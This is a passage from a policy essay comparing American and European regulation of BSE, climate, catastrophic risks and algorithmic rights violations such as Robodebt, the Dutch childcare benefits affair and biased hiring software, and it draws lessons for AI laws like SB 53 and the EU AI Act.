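| Ban on cattle feed made from cattle and similar animals | Britain 1988, EU 1994 | 1997, after a voluntary ban |
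| Ban on British cattle or beef | EU-wide from March 1996 | From July 1989 |
| Limits on blood donors who had lived in Britain | Some countries, none EU-wide | From August 1999 |

For years the British government insisted that BSE could not harm people. It based this on scrapie, a similar disease of sheep with no known human cases in over 200 years. But scientists had never ruled out a link, and the government was in effect treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. In 1990 several countries banned British beef, and France, West Germany and Italy lifted their bans after the EU agreed to tighten its rules. On 20 March 1996 Britain reported a new, fatal human brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which had probably come from infected beef. The EU banned British beef exports a week later. By May 2015 doctors had diagnosed 228 people with the disease, 177 of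 them in Britain.

The early American import ban looks wise in hindsight, but it also cost the United States little. Wiener and Rogers suggest that Europe may have hesitated because it had more to lose. Britain then overcorrected. In 1997 it banned beef on the bone, although its own assessment estimated a 5 percent chance of one extra human case a year in the whole country.

The American rule on blood is a better example of the drawbacks of precaution. In 1999 the FDA told blood banks to refuse anyone who had spent more than six months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, and in 2002 it tightened the limit to three months. It called the original rule precautionary and acknowledged that no transfusion was known to have transmitted the disease. The agency estimated that the stricter version would exclude about 5 percent of donors and remove 72 percent of the remaining risk. New York, which imported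 a quarter of its blood from Europe, feared severe shortages. Britain could not realistically refuse its own population, so it filtered white cells out of donated blood and allowed imports of plasma.

In 2003 British doctors identified the first person who had probably caught vCJD from a transfusion, and they later found a few more. The FDA had therefore guarded against a real danger before anyone could prove it. It lifted the restriction in 2022. This doesn't settle whether the restriction did more good than harm, and Wiener and Rogers found little evidence that any government had carefully weighed the risk of the disease against the risk of a blood shortage.

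### Climate policy since Kyoto

In 1992 the United States and the European Community both signed the UN climate convention, which endorses the weak version of precaution, but their policies later diverged. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the EU agreed to cut its emissions to 8 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, and American negotiators agreed to 7 percent. But the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or demand nothing of developing countries. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify the protocol, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

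Europe then adopted an American method, emissions trading. The United States had cut acid rain by having power stations trade permits for sulphur dioxide, a programme that Wiener calls "hugely successful". In 2005 the EU launched its Emissions Trading System for carbon dioxide. It sets a falling cap on total emissions from power stations, heavy industry and some transport, and companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit. If a power station can cut a tonne for €30 and a cement works for €90, the power station can make the cut and sell its spare allowance to the cement works at a price in between, while total emissions stay under the cap.

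Governments at first gave away too many allowances, and their price fell almost to zero in 2007. After several reforms, the price reached about €100 in early 2023. By 2024, emissions from the power stations and factories in the system had fallen to about half their 2005 level. Subsidies for renewable energy and the decline of some industries also contributed to this fall.

Congress never passed a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions. The House approved one in 2009, but the Senate did not vote on it. Federal policy therefore depended on the Clean Air Act of 1970, which Congress had not written with climate change in mind. In 2009 EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" required the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles and supported its rules for other industries. Those rules changed with the presidency. President Obama's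 rule for power stations never took effect, President Trump replaced it, and President Biden issued another in 2024.

The second Trump administration went further, and in February 2026 EPA revoked the endangerment finding and its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, arguing mainly that the Clean Air Act does not cover global pollution. States and environmental groups sued. The United States had also left the Paris climate agreement for the second time that January. EPA gave oil and gas companies more time to cut methane, though Law360's *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal* reports that appeals judges appeared to doubt whether the agency had followed the proper procedure.

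The burden of proof probably helps explain why European policy has lasted longer. The EU's legislature decided once that emissions must fall, and each company must now account for its own emissions. American regulators relied on a finding that they had to defend in court and a later administration could withdraw. European law can change too. The EU has delayed carbon trading for heating and road fuels from 2027 to 2028, and in December 2025 its negotiators agreed to let foreign credits count towards a small part of its 2040 target.

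EU emissions are now more than a third below their 1990 level, while American emissions are only slightly below theirs. Policy accounts for only part of the gap. The collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1990 also lowered European emissions, and American emissions have fallen by about a fifth since 2005, largely because cheap gas replaced coal. Some American states, including California, run their own carbon markets.

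Europe's concern about carbon also led it to neglect the more familiar danger of air pollution. Diesel cars use less fuel than petrol cars, and many European governments taxed diesel more lightly. By 2011 more than half of the new cars sold in the EU ran on diesel. But diesel engines emit more nitrogen oxides and soot, which damage the heart and lungs. American limits on these pollutants were stricter and better enforced, and in 2015 American regulators exposed the software that Volkswagen had used to cheat in emissions tests.

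### What carries over to AI

None of these cases involved software, so any lesson for AI is an inference. The safest lesson seems to be that attention is selective. The veal scandal led to a lasting ban on other hormones, while trans fats drew far less notice. AI legislators are likewise likely to focus on harms that are easy to picture, such as those addressed by the EU's new ban on AI-made intimate images. A credit model that is slightly too harsh on people with irregular incomes will probably attract less attention, even if it affects more people.

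The burden of proof should matter at least as much. Under an AI law like the original TSCA, a regulator would have to show that a model was dangerous before it could require the tests that might reveal the danger. California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments even if the state hasn't proved anything, but the state cannot order a better assessment. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules are closer to REACH, since they require documentation before sale. The poor quality of many REACH files suggests that regulators will need to check what AI companies write about their own products, and the American backlog suggests that they will need enough staff to do so.

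TSCA also shows the risk of exempting older products, since most of the chemicals it exempted in 1976 have still never been evaluated. The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market could leave a similar gap, though a smaller one if companies replace software more often than industrial chemicals.

The analogy also fails in other ways. Toxicologists can give animals increasing doses of a chemical, record the harm at each dose and set a limit with a margin of safety. Computing power is the nearest thing to a dose in AI law, but doubling it doesn't double the danger. Regulators can measure discrimination by comparing refusal rates between groups, but they have no comparable record for loss of control. A court that demanded the kind of evidence the Fifth Circuit wanted on methylene chloride could therefore block almost any rule on loss of control.

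Chemicals also stay the same after testing, so a 1985 study of methylene chloride still describes the solvent sold today. A developer can retrain an AI model after it is tested, and a customer can connect it to new tools. TSCA allows about five years from the start of an evaluation to a final rule, and EPA has often taken longer. That is a long time for AI, since ChatGPT was released less than five years before SB 53 took effect.

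## Which laws catch rare, extreme harms?

Regulators could eventually count the deaths from methylene chloride or mad cow disease, but some dangers cause no deaths until it is too late to prevent a disaster. Suppose a country of 100 million people faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill one million of them. That amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. But each person's annual risk is only 1 in 100,000, because the disaster is unlikely and would kill only 1 percent of the population. An American's annual risk of dying in a road accident is about twelve times as high. A rule based only on each person's risk could therefore miss the danger, which is why some safety regulators also limit the risk to whole groups.

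Although the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, there is a 99 percent chance that ten years will pass without any deaths, and about a 90 percent chance that a century will. A factory that poisoned 1,000 people every year would soon face inspectors, journalists and lawsuits. The rare disaster has the same expected toll, but there may be no victims to complain for generations.

### Suing before a disaster

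The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe, but it does not let people sue on behalf of the general public. The Court explained in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024) that it can in theory examine a violation only after it has happened. Someone who fears a future violation can bring a case only in "highly exceptional circumstances", with "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the violation is likely to affect them personally. None of the 100 million people in the example could provide such evidence, because they all face the same small risk.

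Lawsuits after a catastrophe don't help much. Compensation can't bring back the dead, and their families may find nobody able to pay it. The US government has used a figure of $7 million per life to assess health regulations, and at that rate a million deaths would cost $7 trillion. A company that could never pay such a sum has less reason to fear being sued for it.

Human rights law partly covers such harms, because it requires governments to take reasonable steps to protect life as well as refrain from taking it. In 1993, a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned city officials of this danger in a report two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act.

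### Older women and the Swiss climate

The 2024 case extended this kind of duty to climate change. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, with an average age of 73, and four individual women argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heatwaves. The judges accepted that heatwaves are especially deadly for older women. They still rejected the four individual complaints, because each woman had to show that she was highly exposed and had a pressing need for individual protection, not just that she belonged to a vulnerable group. One, for example, had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the effects of heat.

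The European Court of Human Rights did allow the association to sue, because it was lawfully established, worked to defend people's rights against climate change and properly represented those affected. It did not have to prove that any of its members would have qualified as victims on their own. The judges reasoned that climate change affects an indefinite number of people, including future generations who have no say in today's decisions. They found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* reports that they identified "critical gaps" in Swiss law, such as the lack of a carbon budget or another numerical limit on national emissions.

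In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on what governments must do about climate change. The court said they have a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that this duty covers the climate. A government must use all means reasonably available to it, including risk assessments and, if necessary, precautionary measures, but it does not have to succeed. The court also held that human rights treaties apply to climate change. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* explains that the opinion was unanimous but is not legally binding.

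### Would the same reasoning cover an AI disaster?

The climate rulings partly solve the problem in the example, since an association can now represent people whose individual risks are too small to support a case. But the European judges relaxed their rules specifically for climate change, so an association worried about AI would have to persuade them to relax them for AI too.

A case about the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic would also have much weaker evidence. The European judges could cite deaths that had already occurred and emission cuts that governments had already promised. The International Court of Justice set a "stringent" standard of care partly because the risk to the climate is "indisputably established". Experts disagree about the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, and there are no past cases. A government might still have to assess the risk and take some precautions, but lawyers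 would find it hard to argue that the stringent standard applied. The duty in the court's opinion also concerns the environment, so they would need to rely on the older and broader principle that a state must not let its territory be used to harm other states.

The right to life applies only if a risk is "real and imminent". In climate cases, the European Court of Human Rights interprets this as a serious and sufficiently ascertainable threat that is reasonably close in time. It decided the Swiss case without settling whether the threat to the women met this test. A forecast that some future model might cause a catastrophe would probably fail the test.

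But a specific warning could be enough. Suppose a government laboratory finds that a chatbot on sale to the public gives reliable instructions for making a nerve agent, and ministers ignore the report. This would closely resemble the case of the rubbish tip in Istanbul. Rights law therefore seems able to cover a known AI danger that a government has neglected, but not an unprecedented one that only some experts expect. Even if a case succeeded, the government would still have considerable freedom to decide what to do, and the United States is not subject to the European court.

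### Extreme harms outside the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires companies to take precautions before selling a high-risk system, so it doesn't depend on a victim suing. But its list of high-risk uses covers only some extreme harms. The list includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, where a failure could kill many people. It leaves out software that designs proteins for drug companies, even though someone might use it to design a toxin.

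The chapter on systemic-risk models fills part of this gap, because it applies whatever the customer does with the model. But it covers only general-purpose models, and a tool that only designs proteins probably isn't one. California's SB 53 would not cover the tool for the same reason. Both laws were written for large, versatile models, but a small specialised model could be more dangerous than a large one in its field.

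The Act also excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid burdening every experiment. The exclusions make sense for most rights violations, since a hiring program that stays in the laboratory cannot reject real applicants. But a laboratory that uses its own model to design new viruses could have a disastrous accident without selling anything, and only other laws, such as those on biological safety, would apply.

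The research gap is narrower for commercial models. The European Commission's guidelines treat a general-purpose model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so a company that plans to sell a systemic-risk model in the EU must consider the risks well before release. The Act may not apply at all to a company that never offers its model to anyone there. SB 53 does better here because training the model is enough for the law to apply.

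The Act's other large exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies, intelligence agencies or private contractors. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the responsibility of each member state, so the legislators had limited room to regulate these systems. If the police later adopt a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. But it would not apply to software that advises commanders on a nuclear launch or to an intelligence agency's automated cyberweapon. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk similarly leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so some of the deadliest possible uses of AI are outside both laws.

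### Why regulators neglect rare disasters

A government that cares about catastrophes can still overlook them. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, contrasts rare catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because each of them gains by taking more. Societies often learn to stop this. When a fishery declines, catches shrink and prices rise, so people have a chance to agree on limits before the fish are gone, whereas a rare catastrophe may come without such warning.

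Wiener gives three main reasons for neglect:

- People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no memory of a disaster that has never happened. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic.
- Mass numbing means that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. A million deaths do not feel a thousand times as bad as a thousand.
- The threat of punishment deters too little when the damage would exceed anything the culprit could pay, or would destroy the courts as well.

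These tendencies don't always lead to neglect. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that people often overestimate dangers that they dread or have seen vividly in films. Many films feature AI, so the public may take its dangers seriously. But frightened people may push politicians to address the scenario in a film instead of the most likely one.

Government procedures also discourage agencies from acting. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs checks the costs and benefits of major rules that agencies propose, but nobody routinely checks a decision to propose nothing. To make AI developers test for dangerous abilities, an agency would have to collect evidence, invite public comments, estimate the benefits and probably defend the rule in court. It could usually skip all of this by ignoring the danger. Livermore also found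 that, as of 2022, no federal agency had taken the lead on advanced AI as the Environmental Protection Agency had on climate.

When agencies do consider a rare disaster, they sometimes treat a small probability as zero. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) says the Supreme Court has allowed this in some circumstances. If an agency ignored every disaster with a yearly probability below 1 in 500, its calculations would leave out the 1,000 expected deaths in the example. Small yearly risks also add up. Livermore calculates that a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike becomes about a 5 percent chance over 50,000 years.

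Economic models can leave out the same disasters. Phillips-Robins found that some of the models behind the US government's estimate of the cost of carbon emissions did not include extreme warming. No public regulatory assessments tried to put a value on preventing bioterrorism or controlling a hostile AI. An official who relied on such figures would underestimate the benefits of regulation even if every number was correct.

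Both writers propose ways to make agencies look for these risks. Phillips-Robins wants each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophes in its field, with experts' estimates of their probability. Livermore wants the White House to lead a review of catastrophic risks that would also consider new laws and research funding. Congress took a step in this direction in December 2022, when it ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, including AI, at least every ten years, which is a long interval for a technology that changes every few months.

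### Weitzman's fat tails

Adding extreme outcomes to an economic model creates a mathematical problem. Extreme values are very rare in a thin-tailed distribution, such as that of human height, where the tallest person on record was 8 feet 11 inches. They are much more common in a fat-tailed distribution. Phillips-Robins gives the example of the American stock market, which once rose by 50 percent in a month. If its monthly changes followed a normal distribution, the largest rise in 150 years would have been about 16 percent.

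In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails can make cost-benefit analysis break down. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poor society than to a rich one. Let *C* be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let η (eta) measure how quickly the value of an extra unit rises as society becomes poorer. A guaranteed extra unit in the future then has an expected value, before any discount for time, of

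*V* = Σ *p*(*C*) × *C*^(−η)

where *p*(*C*) is the probability of each level of consumption. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much once consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level. The table shows what this means for two invented sets of probabilities.

| Future consumption | Value of an extra unit | Thin tail: probability | Added to *V* | Fat tail: probability | Added to *V* |
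|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

With the thin tail, each row adds less than the one before, so *V* stays small however many rows follow. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the last, so *V* grows without limit. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it implies society should spend almost everything it has to avoid the worst outcomes.

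Weitzman expected fat tails to be common because we have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. If we average over all the spreads that fit the data, the result can have a fat tail even if the true distribution has a thin one. His main example was climate change. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate by the UN's climate panel that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a 90 percent chance of warming the planet by two to five degrees. This implies about a 5 percent chance of more than five degrees. If the distribution is normal, there is little chance of more than about six degrees, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 percent.

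The most obvious objection is that the loss can't be infinite. Human extinction is the worst outcome in the model, and people regularly accept small risks of death, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad. The table must therefore end at some row, but as Phillips-Robins notes, the answer then depends heavily on which one. In the fat-tailed case, *V* is 1.1 after two rows and 11.1 after three.

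The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption keeps rising without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck, another economist, argued in 2011 that once we cap that value, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

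These objections refute the claim that society should spend almost everything, but they don't answer Weitzman's more modest point that the ordinary method's result can depend mainly on assumptions about outcomes nobody has observed. This should apply even more to AI than to climate change, because AI researchers have no equivalent of past temperature records.

The value placed on a life also changes how much preventing extinction is worth. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, assuming 12 billion present and future lives worth $50,000 each. Reviewing the book in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* (*Book Reviews*, 2005), Wiener calculated that the six billion people then alive would be worth $42 quadrillion at the government's usual $7 million each. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction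 would therefore be worth $600 million by Posner's figure and $42 billion by Wiener's.

When the stakes are this large, even a far-fetched danger can outweigh a programme that would almost certainly save thousands of lives. Some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a cluster of particles that would crush the Earth into a small lump, and Posner took the possibility seriously. Phillips-Robins answers that we should become more sceptical as the claimed stakes grow, so the probability we assign may fall faster than the stakes rise. He still wants agencies to calculate costs and benefits, but he also wants them to give a plausible argument in words for any result that depends on a tiny probability. This is sensible, though it means agencies can't decide how much to spend from the numbers alone.

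### Sunstein's principle and the risks of precaution

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) that governments facing a possible catastrophe should guard against the worst outcome. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected harm from a catastrophe. Politicians delay when the costs of precautions come now and the benefits come much later. And sometimes we face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that we cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.

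In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejected the strong version of the principle because "it leads in no directions at all". Every option carries some risk, so a rule against all risks forbids both regulation and inaction. He later defended a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophes. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he also insisted that governments consider the cost of a precaution and any dangers it might create.

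Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers can always estimate the probabilities they face. Someone at a pedestrian crossing has to walk or wait, and either choice implies a judgement about the traffic. A government that does nothing about AI is likewise judging that the danger is small. This is a good argument against using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it doesn't show that the implied probability is reliable. Two governments could make the same choice with very different probabilities in mind, and both might lack good evidence.

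Wiener argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that we can't learn from experience, rather than that we are uncertain. Governments are uncertain about many ordinary products too, but they can correct a mistake after the first injuries. They might have much less opportunity to correct a mistake about an engineered pandemic.

The hardest objection to answer is that a precaution can cause the kind of disaster it was supposed to prevent. An attempt to deflect an asteroid could break it into several pieces that hit the Earth. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it. Phillips-Robins makes the same point about AI, which might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. A government that tries only to avoid the worst outcome can't easily choose between allowing a model and banning it, because it can imagine a catastrophe either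 way.

The objection is weaker against some precautions than others. Requiring developers to test models for weapons-related abilities and protect them from theft costs money, but it is hard to see how this could cause a comparable disaster. Banning a whole class of models, however, could delay a vaccine or leave software flaws undiscovered. A government unsure of the probabilities therefore has good reason to start with testing and security, and to demand a more detailed case before imposing a ban.

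### Catastrophes that are not on the list

Legislators also have to decide which catastrophes a law should cover. Suppose that most of a country's electricity companies use the same model for advice on balancing supply and demand. During a cold winter the model makes the same subtle mistake for all of them, their engineers follow its advice, and a long blackout kills 3,000 people. SB 53 would probably not treat this as a catastrophic risk, even though the number of deaths is far above its threshold, because the model did not help anyone make a weapon, did not commit a crime without supervision and did not evade anyone's control.

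Under the EU's more open definition of systemic risk, the company that made the model might have had to consider the blackout. But the company would first have had to think of that risk, and Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 developers they studied had committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

An open definition also has drawbacks. Wiener pointed out in his review of Posner that the lower the probability we consider, the more catastrophes we can imagine. A developer can't test for all of them, and a court may hesitate to fine a developer for missing one the regulator hadn't thought of either. With a list, developers at least know which tests they must run.

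Legislators could combine the two by requiring tests for the listed dangers and letting a regulator add new ones. No regulator in California can do this, because only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions. Livermore's proposed review would invite the public to suggest risks that officials had missed, so an electrical engineer could warn about the blackout before it happened. The regulator would need the power to act on that warning without waiting for a new law.

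## Which laws catch small rights violations spread over many people?

Unlike a rare disaster, a slightly biased hiring program can harm new people every day without anyone noticing. Suppose thousands of employers use the same program to screen job applications. In one year it screens 2 million qualified applicants from one ethnic group and wrongly rejects 6 percent of them, compared with 4 percent of qualified applicants from other groups. That is 120,000 wrongful rejections, 40,000 more than the 80,000 the group would have had at the lower rate.

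California's SB 53 would not cover this harm. Nobody died, the rejections were not a single incident, and the program did nothing that the law counts as a cause of catastrophe. A simple screening program is probably not a frontier model either. The lost pay might be large enough, totalling $1.2 billion if each of the 40,000 people lost $30,000, but the law counts only damage to property or loss of it. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes "intangible property", but a job that someone never got is hard to describe as property of any kind. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, referred instead to "rights in money or property". That wording might have made it slightly easier to count lost wages, but the harm would still not have met the law's other requirements.

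The EU AI Act covers the program as a high-risk system, so the provider must check it for bias before the sale and monitor how it performs afterwards. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and an applicant who used her right to an explanation would not learn how the program treated 2 million other people. Whether anyone discovers the 40,000 extra rejections therefore depends on how well the provider looks for them and whether an authority checks.

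### Robodebt

Such a harm can last for years even when every victim gets a letter about it. In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated system, soon known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. According to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), the system calculated debts by averaging income data from the tax office. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then truthfully reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would record A$1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight she was on benefits and issue a demand for repayment. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning.

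*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a public inquiry, estimates that the government claimed A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The New Daily (2026) reports that some victims went without food and some took their own lives.

The people affected, public servants, community groups and lawyers all warned about the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying solely on averaged income until November 2019. Some people had won their appeals long before then. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and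 each one settled only a single person's debt. The appeals system gave the tribunal no way to stop the scheme, so the department could accept a defeat and use the same method on everyone else.

Test cases in the Federal Court and a class action finally caught the scheme's rights violations. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the first settlement, which the court approved in June 2021. SBS reported that this settlement did not account for evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case, and in June 2026, eleven years after the scheme began, the court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants.

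SB 53 would not have covered Robodebt. The AI Act lists decisions about public benefits as high-risk, but it probably would not have covered Robodebt either, because Robodebt, like HMRC's database comparison, only followed rules written by people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. From about 2005 to 2019 it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could mean a family had to repay the whole year's benefit, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

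Unlike Robodebt, this scheme used machine learning. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 to be unlawful and discriminatory. But the model only helped choose whom to check. Officials also chose groups of parents to investigate themselves, and the tax authority demanded full repayment because of how it read the law.

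The lawyer Eva González Pérez began to uncover the pattern while representing parents who had used the same childminding agency. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of those families. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL then pursued the story, as did the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000.

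If the AI Act's high-risk rules had applied, the tax authority would probably have had to assess the model's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and the nationality indicator should have been easy to spot. The rule on full repayment would have remained, because it was not part of the software. Parents challenged that rule in court, but the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019. Their losses were large and they knew about them, so the affair partly shows that access to a court is not enough if the court accepts a harsh rule.

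### Why individual complaints miss the pattern

Most victims of the hiring program would never reach a court. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) explains why by distinguishing three types of harm. An applicant who loses a job because of her ethnicity suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms within a group, here 40,000 people. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares, such as living in a country that treats its citizens equally.

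The distinction between collective and societal harm matters because it affects who can go to court. If only the rejected applicants have been harmed, normally only they or their representatives can sue, but harm to society as well is a reason to let a civil rights group or a public authority act without first finding a victim.

Smuha identifies two obstacles that fit the hiring program. The "knowledge gap problem" is that people often don't know that a system has harmed them and couldn't prove it if they did. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, and she can't see the rejection rates for other groups. The "threshold problem" is that the loss can seem too small to justify the cost of a challenge. Few people would hire a lawyer over one unanswered application. A third obstacle is that people sometimes consent to a practice in return for some benefit, which can weaken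 a challenge brought on their behalf.

Claimants may also be unable to prove that the disparity harmed them. The program wrongly rejected 120,000 people in the first group, and 80,000 of them would have been wrongly rejected even at the lower error rate. The disparity accounts for the other 40,000, but nobody can tell who they are. Each of the 120,000 therefore has only a one-in-three chance of having been rejected because of the disparity. If a court required every claimant to show that the disparity more likely than not caused her rejection, all 120,000 would lose.

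Employers might not notice the pattern either. Suppose 10,000 employers each screen 200 qualified applicants from the first group and 200 from other groups. At each employer, the program would wrongly reject an average of 12 people from the first group and 8 from the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pattern becomes unmistakable only when someone combines the employers' data.

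### Evidence from real hiring systems

American enforcement agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. They divide a group's selection rate by the rate for the most successful group, and a result below 0.8 suggests "adverse impact", which may justify an investigation. The invented program passes easily, with a ratio of 0.98, because it accepts 94 percent of qualified applicants from one group and 96 percent from the others. But a qualified person in the first group is 50 percent more likely to be wrongly rejected. When most people are accepted, comparing acceptance rates can make a disparity in wrongful rejections look trivial.

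The best recent evidence comes from pymetrics, a company whose software scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which also passes the four-fifths test. But examining each job separately, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the jobs with enough data. Those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

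If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected jobs at the same rate as the most successful group, another 40,833 applications would have gone forward. The researchers probably undercounted, since about 60 percent of applicants had not stated their race. Their figures don't prove unlawful discrimination, because an employer may be able to justify a test that predicts performance. The disparities occurred even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from its models before using them.

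Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4 percent of people who applied for ten jobs got no recommendation at all, more than expected if the ten decisions had been independent. When they simulated wider job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. An applicant turned away by one biased manager can try another company, but this helps less if the next company uses the same supplier.

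Human decisions can add to the problem. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Men and women did equally well overall. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, women reached the shortlist at only 79 percent of the men's rate, and nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data at all, although this age group made up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. The records did not include candidates' skills or experience, and the supplier did not reveal how its search worked, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap came from the software. (Galdón-Clavell founded the firm that carried out the audit and sells such audits.)

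Newer systems may have different biases. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, gave 29 language models invented candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. In past experiments, human employers gave disabled candidates 41 percent fewer positive responses, so an employer that switched to a language model might discriminate less overall. But the bias was similar across models from different companies, so a disabled person could face it at one employer after another. The profiles also stated each candidate's race, sex and disability, which real applications often don't.

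### Did New York City's audit law find the bias?

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

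Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies can use the same program and only one may have to publish an audit, because it gives the program's score more weight than any other factor.

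The published audits have many gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of them. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so the law does reveal some disparities. But 83 percent lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and employers may rely on figures pooled from many companies. Some audits used made-up test data, including one that generated applicants' scores at random. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question, and 28 percent if those people resembled the applicants with known data.

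The law has gaps that more inspectors would not close. It sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to fix or stop using a program with a bad result, so even a perfect audit might not change anything. It also does not cover age or disability, so its audits would miss the absence of older people in Barcelona and the bias against disabled candidates in language models. Because the city's guidance allows pooled data, an audit of pymetrics could have reported the reassuring overall ratio and left out the jobs with adverse impact.

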